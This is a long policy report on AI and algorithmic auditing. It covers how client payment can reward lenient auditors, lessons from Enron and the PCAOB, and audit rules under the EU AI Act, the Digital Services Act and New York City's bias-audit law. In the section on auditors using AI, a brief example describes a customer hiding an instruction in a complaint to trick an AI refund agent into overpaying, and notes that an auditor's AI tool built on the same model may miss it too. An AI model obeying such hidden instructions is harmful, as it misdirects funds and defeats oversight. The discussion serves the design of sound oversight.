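Liability is probably the hardest of these to set at the right level. Suppose a careless audit costs the bank $2 million, but the bank has only a 2% chance of winning a case against the auditor. The auditor's expected cost is $40,000, half of one year's fee. Unlimited liability with a much lower burden of proof would make auditors more careful, but many would then refuse to audit risky systems, which most need an audit.

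Courts also need criteria for judging the auditor's work. Without them, a judge would struggle to tell whether an auditor was negligent or just unlucky. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations*, part of a 2024 US government report, points out that evaluations presented as audits will require criteria for both the audit and the auditor.

### How client payment favours lenient auditors

A company that chooses its own auditor can shop around. Suppose the maker knows its system breaches the limit, and each auditor it approaches has a 20% chance of missing the problem. With one auditor, the maker has a 20% chance of a pass. If it can quietly drop an auditor who finds the problem and try another, up to five in all, its chance rises to 67%:

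> 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

Requiring the maker to register each audit before it starts would expose this. Listed companies in the US already have to disclose when they change financial auditors and whether they disagreed with the former auditor.

Shopping for auditors also affects those who would never knowingly pass a bad system. If a thorough audit takes 300 hours and a superficial one takes 60, the superficial auditor can charge much less, and a client that only wants the certificate has little reason to pay more. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor's commentary on the White House accord, says a credible market protects those who do the work properly "from being undercut by those who don't". NTIA's *Required Evaluations* cites a commenter who expected market incentives, if they had any effect at all, to favour lax audits.

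Small assessors' independence is especially at risk. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes many as vulnerable to direct financial dependence on the AI companies they evaluate. An assessor that gets 60% of its income from one client could go out of business if that client left.

Defenders of the client-pays model argue that an auditor's reputation is worth more than any one fee. This is often true of the firm, but the person running the audit may have different incentives.

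### Enron, Sarbanes-Oxley and the PCAOB

Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms when its client Enron, a US energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001. Enron had used a network of partnerships to hide debt and inflate its profits, and Andersen had approved its accounts. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. The total was under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm could have survived losing Enron, but the career of the Houston partner who led the audit depended on this client.

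Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents as an investigation approached. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002, and Andersen stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, long after the business had collapsed.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which changed how US public companies are audited. An auditor may no longer sell an audit client services such as bookkeeping, designing financial information systems or running its internal audit. The lead partner must rotate off the audit after five years. If a member of the audit team becomes the client's chief financial officer, the firm generally can't audit that client for a year. A committee of independent directors, rather than management, now hires the auditor and sets the fee.

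The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which replaced the profession's own supervision of public company audits. The board registers audit firms, sets their standards and inspects their work. It inspects firms with more than 100 public clients every year and the others at least every three years. It can fine a firm or bar it from auditing public companies. Compulsory levies, mainly on public companies, fund the board, so no auditor can threaten to withhold its funding.

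In a 2011 study, DeFond and Lennox found evidence that the new system drove out weak auditors. They reported that more than 600 small audit firms left the market after the act. Those firms had been of lower quality than the ones that stayed, and their former clients got stricter audits from their new auditors.

The act did not end the problem. In 2023, PCAOB inspectors found that auditors had lacked sufficient evidence for their opinions in 46% of the audits reviewed. Inspectors deliberately choose riskier audits, and an opinion based on too little evidence may still be correct, so this does not mean that 46% of company accounts were wrong. But the figure is high for a profession with detailed standards, qualified staff and a powerful supervisor. AI auditors mostly lack all three, although accreditation under ISO rules provides some supervision for certification bodies.

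Sarbanes-Oxley also left the basic arrangement in place, since the audited company still pays.

### Other ways to pay

The best evidence on changing who pays auditors comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 factories. For a randomly selected group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

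Under the old arrangement, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution. The researchers tested the changes together, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the payment pool alone. An AI auditor's judgement about a company's safeguards is also much harder to check than a smoke measurement, which engineers can repeat fairly easily.

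| Who pays and chooses | Main advantage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The maker does both | The auditor gets to know the system, and work can start quickly | The maker can reward leniency |
| Makers pay into a pool, and its managers choose | No single maker controls an auditor's income | Makers with simple systems subsidise complex ones, and the industry may gain control of the pool |
| The maker pays, and a regulator assigns the auditor | The maker can't shop around | The regulator needs expertise and may come under political pressure |
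| An insurer does both | The payer loses money if the auditor misses an expensive fault | The insurer has little reason to look for harms that never lead to a claim |

A pool need not be expensive. If 40 makers each paid in $50,000 a year, it would have $2 million, enough for 25 audits at $80,000 each, or one audit of each maker about every 19 months. But that fee would be trivial for a large technology company and ruinous for a start-up, so it would have to rise with size or risk. Writing about standards, Desai similarly warns that parts of the market will go without assurance if it costs too much for small developers.

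techUK, the trade association for UK technology companies, reports in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap takes its next step* that insurers are already factoring assurance practices into coverage decisions. As with AIUC, an insurer's incentive to hire a strict auditor depends on how much of the risk it carries itself.

Having a regulator assign auditors probably protects best against shopping for a lenient one, provided the regulator can tell good auditors from bad ones. Until it can, assigning them at random from a short list of qualified firms would give much of the same protection.

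### Missing auditors in AI research

Researchers who design AI audits often don't specify who should carry them out. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews work on system integration audits, which examine how the parts of an AI system work with one another and with the people and systems around them. Such an audit of a customer-service agent that refunds bank fees would cover the language model, the payment program and the staff who handle disputes, because each could work well alone but fail in combination.

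Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents, drawn from their own collection and a November 2024 search of six databases, and kept 58. Only 26 of these (44.8%) use the word "auditor", and most of those don't state the auditor's position or qualifications. The researchers don't say how many papers name an external auditor, but they report that most don't and that nearly 75% use an internal approach. Fewer than 5%, or at most two papers, refer to an established standard or certification.

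They contrast this with aerospace, where independent auditors have specified training and follow a standard. They conclude that the AI audits in their sample are closer to evaluations than to formal audits.

The review is weaker evidence about what companies do. About two-thirds of its papers propose an audit method instead of applying an existing one, and academic databases miss much commercial work. The review also excluded the ISO and IEEE standards themselves, and its search was done before ISO published its rules for AI certifiers.

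Auditors rely on insiders partly for access to data and models. Developers take part in 46.6% of the audits, especially those that need such access. Outside researchers who audited the hiring platform Pymetrics covered only one product because they could not get access to others. A rule that requires independence but gives auditors no right of access could therefore make audits more impartial but less informative.

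### When the auditor uses AI

Auditors are starting to use AI agents themselves, partly because an agent can check every transaction where a person would check a sample. Their regulators have limited information about the results. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, the UK's Financial Reporting Council found that none of the six largest audit firms formally monitored how automated tools affected the quality of their audits.

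Auditors' AI tools create a problem that rules about money don't address. Suppose a customer hides an instruction in a complaint and tricks a company's AI refund agent into paying $500 instead of $50. If an outside auditor reads the complaints with an AI tool that runs on the same language model as the agent, the tool may well fall for the same trick, even though the auditor is financially independent of the company.

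Ghanem and Al-Bander express this with a formula. If the agent and the auditor each miss a fraction *p* of faults, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, then:

> Share of faults both miss = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

Suppose each misses 10% of faults. If their misses are unrelated (ρ = 0), both miss only 1% of faults. If they always miss the same ones (ρ = 1), both miss 10%, and the auditor adds nothing. Using several AI auditors helps less than one might expect. In an earlier study that the two researchers cite, nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to only about two independent ones. That implies a correlation of roughly 0.44, at which both parties in the example would miss about 5% of faults. But the judges were grading text, so the figure may not carry over to audits.

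Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore propose grading an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on three scales.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | The auditor's AI | The evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | Same model and tools as the client's | The agent's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | A different version of the model, with some shared tools | Logs that the provider could alter |
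| 2 | An outside firm that the client pays | A different model family, vendor and tools | Signed records that reveal later changes |
| 3 | An auditor whom a regulator, insurer or other third party appoints and pays | No shared AI component, with fixed checks that anyone can repeat | Records from hardware that proves which code produced them |

An auditor's overall independence grade is the lowest of its grades on the individual scales. A regulator-appointed auditor would get 3 for control, but 0 overall if it ran the client's model on the agent's own account of its work. If the auditor or the client withholds details of its AI, the grade on the scale those details affect can't exceed 1. Whatever the grade, a named person has to sign the audit opinion and be free to refuse.

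The two researchers also warn that authentic evidence can be incomplete. For example, a signed log may contain only the first half of a day's refunds, so they want each important record to state what it covers and what it leaves out.

In the worst case the researchers calculate, an internal team with a different AI and tamper-evident records reports 52% of the faults that the agent missed. An outside firm that uses the client's model family reports only 9%. These percentages follow from assumptions, including that an internal team reports 60% of the faults it catches and an outside firm 90%. The comparison gives an auditor good reason to choose a different model from the client's, but the figures are not measured detection rates.

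The single grade can also mislead. The internal team gets a 1, but in the model it does better than an audit graded 2 on every scale, which reports 46%. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge this and require auditors to publish all three grades. A bank could then see, for example, that an outside firm relied on logs the supplier could have rewritten.

### Who should supervise AI auditors

Raji, Xu, Honigsberg and Ho (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, compared audit systems in fields such as finance, health and environmental regulation. They concluded that requiring audits is unlikely to make companies accountable unless lawmakers also settle who may audit, what access auditors get and what happens after a bad result. They recommend an oversight board to vet auditors and a national incident reporting system whose reports would help decide what to audit. They focus on outsiders the company did not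 choose, such as researchers and journalists. A board could give them access to a company's system even if the company would never hire them.

*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim and colleagues, 2024) argues that publishing ever more audit standards can do harm, because the standards will conflict and fall out of date as AI changes. It proposes a permanent board to develop and update them, drawing on experience from aviation, nuclear power and accounting. A commenter quoted by NTIA had suggested a similar board, for risk assessment standards, to avoid duplicating the cost of developing audit standards.

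A standards board and an oversight board would do different work. The standards board might require auditors to trace test data back to its source, but only a body with powers like the PCAOB's could inspect an audit firm's files, find that the firm had not done this, and bar the firm from auditing. A single organisation doing both could correct a standard as soon as its inspectors found a loophole, but it might be slow to admit that its own standard was at fault.

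In June 2026, two members of Congress released a discussion draft that would create licensed auditors for frontier models. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license these "independent verification organizations", according to *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* by Fathom, which has spent two years promoting this approach. A licence gives the supervisor leverage because a firm that loses it can no longer do the audits.

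The UK has started with the people who do audits. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the UK's technology ministry, counts 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market and about 12,500 employees, but describes the quality of their services as unclear. DSIT considered three ways to improve it:

- certifying or registering individual professionals
- certifying particular processes, such as a bias audit
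- accrediting assurance firms

DSIT preferred the first for now. It judged the market too immature for the other two, since best practice is still developing and a certificate might imply agreement that doesn't exist. It also thought that setting up a regulated professional body immediately "may be premature". This is a reasonable order for building a profession, but it leaves buyers with little protection in the meantime, because a qualified person can still work for a firm that depends on one client.

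By June 2026, the government had launched the consortium promised in the roadmap. BCS, the professional body for IT, leads it for an initial year, and the members include UKAS, BSI and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation. The consortium's tasks include a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a map of the information auditors need, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. A voluntary code can help honest auditors resist pressure from clients, but auditors who don't sign it can ignore it. BSI also sells AI audits and certification, so it has a commercial interest in which skills the framework recognises.

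The roadmap also promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, with applications opening in spring 2026. The fund would help improve the tests auditors use, which is a separate problem from how auditors are supervised.

### Audit washing and the problem of trust

A company engages in "audit washing" when it uses an inadequate audit to look trustworthy. Goodman and Trehu (2022) warned in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* that such audits could hide problems. For example, a clean data security audit does harm if it stops a bank from asking how its system treats older applicants. CDT also warns that a badly designed system of third-party assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

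The sociologist and accountant Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that people who demand an audit because they don't trust an organisation then have to trust the auditor. If the auditor fails, they add a supervisor, whom they also have to trust. Power called many audits "rituals of verification", which reassure people whether or not they find anything out. He also observed that auditors often check an organisation's control systems instead of its work, and that organisations then reshape themselves to be easy to audit.

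In a later case in financial auditing, the supervisor's own staff were the weak point, as Power's argument would suggest. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, through former PCAOB employees it had hired and a contact still at the board. KPMG staff then reviewed and improved the paperwork for those audits. In 2019, KPMG paid a $50 million penalty for this and for cheating on internal training exams.

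Power is right that no number of layers removes the need for trust. But an extra layer can change what an auditor gains by cheating. Suppose an auditor passes a bad system to keep an $80,000 client, and a supervisor repeats one audit in 20. Cheating stops paying if the penalty exceeds $1.6 million:

> $80,000 ÷ 0.05 = $1,600,000

Losing a licence could easily cost a firm more than that. The supervisor doesn't have to check every audit, but it does have to choose unpredictably which ones to check, which is why the leaked lists were so damaging. It also has to recognise a bad audit. It can rerun the test if the criterion is a 5-point limit on a defined set of applications, but if the criterion is "appropriate evaluation of relevant risks", it can only offer another opinion, and Power's objection applies almost in full.

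## Audits required by law in the European Union and New York City

The EU's AI Act, the EU's Digital Services Act and New York City's Local Law 144 all require companies to have their algorithmic systems examined, but in very different ways. Legislators imposed these requirements because people affected by a system may have no leverage over its maker. A rejected loan applicant, for example, can't pressure the maker of a credit-scoring system to allow an independent audit the way a bank can by refusing to buy it.

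| | EU AI Act | Digital Services Act | Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Mainly makers of high-risk AI systems | Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Employers and employment agencies that screen people in New York City with certain automated tools |
| Criteria | Requirements for the system and for the maker's quality management | The platform's duties under the act, including its own risk assessment | A list of calculations, with no pass mark |
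| Who examines | Usually the maker, sometimes a notified body | An independent auditor that the platform pays | An independent auditor |
| Output | A declaration of conformity, plus a certificate if a notified body took part | A public report with a positive or negative opinion | A public summary of selection rates and impact ratios |
| Record so far | None, because the duties start in December 2027 | Yearly reports since 2024 | Few published audits since July 2023 |

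### Two duties under the AI Act

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses that count as high-risk, including credit scoring, hiring, exam marking and border control. A system can also be high-risk because it performs a safety function in a product that EU law already regulates, such as a lift or a medical device. The act calls the maker of a system the "provider".

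Under Article 9, the provider must run a risk management system throughout the AI system's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and reduce them. It must also test the AI system against metrics and thresholds that it set beforehand. The maker of the credit-scoring system therefore couldn't ignore harm to applicants just because it costs the company nothing. Nor could it measure an approval gap of 7.5 percentage points between age groups and then set its limit at 8. But Article 9 lets the provider choose the limit and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

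Article 43 separately requires the provider to show that the system meets all the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 before selling it. Besides risk management, these requirements cover training data, technical documentation, automatic logs, instructions for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

Suppose the maker has handled the age gap well, but its system doesn't record which version produced each score. Its risk management might satisfy Article 9, but the system would still fail the conformity assessment because Article 12 requires logs that make its operation traceable.

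### Self-assessment and notified bodies

The AI Act has two main procedures for assessing conformity. In the one set out in Annex VI, the provider does the assessment itself. It verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, checks the technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and confirms that it designed and monitors the system as documented. It then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark, which the EU uses across many products to indicate that they meet its rules.

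Under Annex VII, a notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. It can study the training and test data, demand more tests or run its own. If it still can't reach a conclusion, it can request access to the trained model. A provider that passes gets a certificate, which lasts up to four years for Annex III systems. The notified body then carries out periodic audits, and changes that could affect compliance need its approval.

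| High-risk system | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Biometrics, such as face recognition, if the provider fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications | The provider chooses Annex VI or Annex VII |
| Biometrics in other cases | Annex VII |
| Other Annex III uses, including credit scoring, hiring, education, policing and migration | Annex VI |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | The procedure in the law on that product, which often involves a notified body |

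The maker of the credit-scoring system would assess its own product, as would the maker of a hiring tool. The CE mark would rest on the maker's own declaration, though a bank that saw the mark might assume that an outsider had tested the scores.

Lam and colleagues cite an argument that the AI Act's conformity assessments should count as audits even though the act doesn't use that word. This is plausible for Annex VII, but an Annex VI assessment is at most an internal audit. Notified bodies must be independent of the providers they assess, so Lam and colleagues' statement that the act has no guidelines on independence is accurate only for Annex VI.

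EU legislators relied on self-assessment because product certifiers had little experience with the risks of systems such as credit scoring, and requiring outside assessment of every system could have created long queues. The Commission can later extend Annex VII to more uses. Meanwhile, national authorities can demand a provider's documentation and fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

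Fines deter providers from knowingly signing false declarations, but they do much less to prevent honest mistakes. The maker that unknowingly left 400 older applicants out of its test data would have signed its declaration in good faith, and Annex VI does not specifically require it to check the data with the lender.

### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

Many of the EU AI Act's requirements are broad. Article 15, for example, calls for an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Harmonised standards are meant to turn such terms into criteria a provider can check its system against.

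According to the European Commission's request for the standards, a high-risk system that conforms to a harmonised standard cited in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, as far as the standard covers them. An authority can rebut this presumption with evidence. A provider may choose not to follow the standards, but it then has to show by other means that its system complies.

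For biometric systems, the standards also affect who assesses the system. A company that sells face recognition for identifying people in crowds can do its own assessment if harmonised standards cover all the relevant requirements and it follows them in full. If it follows them only in part, it needs an outside assessor, called a notified body. Finishing a standard may therefore reduce the amount of outside assessment.

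The first of these standards is EN 18286, which sets requirements for a provider's quality management system. Its draft was called prEN 18286. According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), CEN and CENELEC adopted the final text on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission cited it.

EN 18286 mainly helps providers meet Article 17 of the EU AI Act, which requires them to have a quality management system. If the maker of a credit-scoring system follows the standard, an inspector has good reason to accept the maker's procedures for testing and for handling complaints. The maker gets no presumption that its scores are accurate or its training data suitable. Those requirements need their own standards, and EN 18286 is only one of a planned set.

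In November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the way committees write EU standards for AI more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate isn't enough

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't create a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act, because the European Commission hasn't cited ISO/IEC 42001 as a harmonised standard under the act.

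The AI Act applies to each high-risk system, while an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers only the scope the company chose. The act also imposes legal duties that there is no reason to include in a voluntary international standard, such as reporting serious incidents to European authorities.

EN 18286 covers these duties. The subjects listed in BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026) include monitoring after sale, reporting serious incidents, changes to AI systems, consultation on fundamental rights, and estimating the risk to affected people. The standard also explains how it corresponds to ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001. A company certified to either of those can therefore probably reuse much of its work, such as staff training records and internal audits, and concentrate on the requirements it doesn't yet meet.

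### The July 2026 delay

The duties for high-risk AI were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems, which include credit-scoring and hiring tools. An amending regulation that came into force six days before that date postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028.

The recitals of the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attribute the heavier-than-expected burden on companies partly to late standards and to delays in setting up the national bodies and procedures for conformity assessment. Without the amendment, a provider would have had to show conformity before most of the detailed criteria existed, in some cases to a notified body not yet designated. An online guide also called *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls the summary "the AI Act was delayed" misleading, because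 the duties already in force remain and the amendment adds two new bans.

The amendment also makes bias testing easier. A company can't check whether its system treats ethnic groups differently without knowing applicants' ethnicity, but EU privacy law restricts the use of such data. The AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems use it in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. The amendment extends this permission, under strict safeguards, to companies that deploy high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems. A bank that buys a credit-scoring system could therefore use data on its customers' ethnicity to test the system for bias if it had no less intrusive way to do so.

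### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires the very largest platforms to undergo independent audits. Under Article 34, companies such as Meta and TikTok must assess the systemic risks of their services every year, including the spread of illegal content and harm to minors, elections and public health, and keep the supporting documents for at least three years. Under Article 37, an independent auditor then checks whether the platform met its duties under the act, including the duty to assess risks.

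The platform chooses and pays the auditor, within limits. The auditor may not sell the platform other services connected with the audited matters in the 12 months before or after the audit. It can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. It must have expertise in risk management and the necessary technical skills. The platform must give it access to all relevant data and premises.

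Delegated Regulation 2024/436, which contains the detailed rules, requires reasonable assurance. According to *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), the Commission also told auditors in its draft to analyse the chance of a wrong conclusion using the same three factors that accountants use.

The auditor reaches a conclusion on each duty and then gives an overall opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is "positive", the report has to recommend specific measures and a timetable, according to the text of Article 37 in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023). The platform then has a month to adopt the recommendations or explain why it won't, and it later publishes the audit report with confidential parts removed.

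A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. A platform that meets 59 of 60 duties but leaves a detail out of its advertising archive gets the same overall opinion as one that fails 30. An accountant could write that the first platform complied "except for" one matter. Readers of these reports therefore need the conclusions on individual duties to tell such platforms apart.

### What the published platform audits cover

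The first reports appeared in 2024, and large accounting firms dominate the work. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) lists EY reports on nine services, including Facebook, YouTube, Snapchat, Pinterest, Apple's App Store and Google Search. EY also audited Instagram. KPMG audited TikTok and called its report an "independent practitioner's assurance report", a phrase from the accountants' standards.

These firms know how to collect evidence and write a conclusion. *Doing Audits Right?* is concerned with sampling, which is much harder on a platform than in a set of accounts. Suppose one in every 10,000 videos that a platform recommends to teenagers promotes self-harm. An auditor who examines 1,000 random recommendations has about a 90% chance of seeing none:

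> 0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.90

If one in 10,000 of a platform's recommendations is harmful, an auditor would need a random sample of about 30,000 for a 95% chance of finding even one. At that rate, a platform that makes a billion recommendations a day would make 100,000 harmful ones. The auditor could instead sample the accounts of teenagers who have searched for topics related to the harm, but would then need to justify that choice.

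The duty to assess risks is harder to audit because the Digital Services Act contains no standard for how much harm is too much. If a platform rates the risk from such videos as low, an auditor can check that the platform did the assessment on time, consulted its data and kept its documents, but would need such a standard to conclude that the rating is wrong. The detailed rules let auditors take the platform's own benchmarks into account, so the company can influence the criteria for its own audit.

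Research on the quality of the reports is still limited. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examines first-wave audits of Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, focusing particularly on whether users get meaningful control over what the platforms recommend. It presents algorithmic auditing as a way to strengthen compliance. The paper describes its sample as the complete set of published first-wave reports on major social media platforms, but EY's reports on YouTube, Snapchat and Pinterest suggest the set is incomplete. The sample also contains no marketplaces or search engines.

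*Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) argues that rules like these lay the foundations for an algorithmic auditing industry. They have created steady demand for audits, and auditors in the European Union have stronger rights of access than those in New York.

### What New York's bias audit must calculate

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* prohibits using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen job candidates, or employees seeking promotion, unless the tool has had a bias audit in the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law in July 2023.

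If a tool selects candidates, the auditor calculates the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, such as Asian women. Gaps can appear in the combinations that don't show up in the broader categories. In a sample audit in the city's rules, Native American applicants as a whole have an impact ratio of 0.85, but Native American women have a ratio of 0.79.

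If a tool gives scores instead, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. The result can look reassuring but have little to do with who gets the job. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of those are men, women are a quarter as likely as men to get an interview. The city's rules would not require the audit to report this gap.

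The rules set no minimum impact ratio. In the city's second sample audit, of a tool that scores "culture fit", Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool, although it might still face a discrimination claim. The audit doesn't cover age or disability.

The city modelled its calculations on the federal Uniform Guidelines, but its own rules contain the formula, so auditors can keep using it after the guidelines' rescission.

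The auditor normally analyzes data from the tool's actual use. An employer with too little data can rely on test data, and several employers can pool their records. The auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but the summary must include the group's size and selection or scoring rate.

The independence rule excludes anyone who helped develop, distribute or use the tool. It also excludes anyone who, during the audit, works for the employer or the vendor or has a significant financial interest in either. The employer may choose and pay the auditor, and the rule doesn't require the auditor to have any qualifications. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act bans auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, but this rule doesn't ban the auditor from selling the employer advice. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the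 rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### Few employers published anything

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, studied how employers responded in the law's first months. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits and notices as a job seeker might. They spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, mostly chosen at random from companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates or offered many internships.

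The students found 18 audit reports (5% of employers) and 13 notices to candidates (3%). Only 11 employers had published both. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, the students found 14 reports and 12 notices.

These figures don't mean that 95% of employers broke the law. Some might not use such a tool, or might use one in a way the law doesn't cover. Others may have emailed the notice to applicants, and the students didn't apply for the jobs. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and can't tell whether the law required one. The sample also leans towards professional jobs, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

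Much of the uncertainty comes from the definition of a covered tool. The law covers a tool that substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. If the staffing company gives the tool's score a weight of 50% and a recruiter's rating 30%, the company needs an audit. If the company changes the weights to 40% each, it no longer needs one, even if almost the same people get interviews.

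Consumer Reports, a non-profit that tests products, wrote to the employers to check the results. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One employer that used such tools had stopped using them for jobs in New York City.

### Results missing from view

The 18 employers' reports included 13 different audits with 386 impact ratios, only nine of which were below 0.80. But the auditors in a related study thought that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that threshold. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. Wright and colleagues also learned of one employer that had taken down an audit with low ratios before their search began. They couldn't establish why, and the employer may have stopped using the tool.

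Employers with bad results have a strong reason to hide them. After a first violation, the city can fine an employer up to $1,500 a day, or about $547,500 a year. If an employer thinks it has a 2% chance of paying that much, its expected fine is about $11,000. If publishing a ratio of 0.73 would raise its chance of losing a $1 million discrimination case by 5 percentage points, the expected cost of publishing is $50,000. These probabilities are invented, but a company's lawyers could easily reach a similar conclusion.

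In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) assembled a larger collection of 116 audits from 44 reports, published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They searched for more than a year and found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue.

In this collection, 53% of audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.80. The earlier finding of nine low ratios out of 386 counted individual ratios rather than audits, so both figures can be accurate. The city's sample audit contains 23 ratios. If each ratio independently had a 2.3% chance of being low, the rate in the earlier finding, about 40% of audits that size would contain at least one. Small groups also produce low ratios by chance, so a single low ratio is weak evidence against a tool.

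Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants hadn't given their race or sex, and in several audits most hadn't. This can change the ratio between groups substantially. Suppose 200 of 500 men (40%) and 144 of 400 women (36%) advance, so the women's rate divided by the men's is 0.90. Another 100 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 100 were women and none advanced, the women's rate would be 144 out of 500, or 28.8%, and the ratio would be 0.72. If all 100 were women who advanced, the ratio would be 1.22.

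Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.80. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants resembled the others demographically, the share fell to 28%.

Some audits were poor. About 16% of the reports relied on test data, and one auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function, which can reveal almost nothing about how the tool scores real applicants. In 54% of audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor compares every group with the most successful one, as the rules require. One auditor reported that tools had "passed" its standards even when most applicants' demographic data was missing. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had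 failed a tool.

### What the auditors reported

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 auditors and other experts for *Auditing Work* between July 2023 and January 2024. Most of the auditors liked the aims of New York City's law but didn't think it worked well. One called it "the first pancake", meaning a flawed but necessary first attempt.

Getting data was one of the auditors' main difficulties. New York City's law applies to employers, but the vendors that sell the tools often hold the records and can refuse to release them or insist on a confidentiality agreement. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor. Under the Digital Services Act, by contrast, the company that runs the system must give the auditor access to it.

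The interviewees also said that audits could easily mislead. One said that a dishonest auditor could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", because the city's guidance hardly covered sampling. Some auditors inferred applicants' race or sex from their names, although the city doesn't allow this. One client had no data on sex and assumed an even split because the national population is about half male and half female, an assumption that wouldn't help show whether the tool favoured men.

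There was little agreement on what an auditor was. Some interviewees calculated the ratios and wrote the report, while others prepared companies for an audit, advised them on reducing bias or certified other people's audits. Some thought giving advice made their audits better, and others thought it made an auditor less independent. A few early audits came from another department of the same employer, which the final rules on independence don't permit.

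Groves and colleagues invited 42 people to take part in their study, but not every auditor with a published audit agreed. Those who did had a commercial interest in clearer rules and more demand for audits. Their complaints about data are still credible, because Gerchick and colleagues found the same problems in the published documents.

### How the city enforced the law

The city relied on complaints to find violations, but a job seeker is unlikely to know that an employer uses a tool, or how much weight the tool gets. When Wright and colleagues published their study, they knew of no complaints to the department. A year later, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action.

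In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the main findings for July 2023 to June 2025. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The staff also made test calls to the city's 311 hotline about automated hiring tools, and 75% never reached the department.

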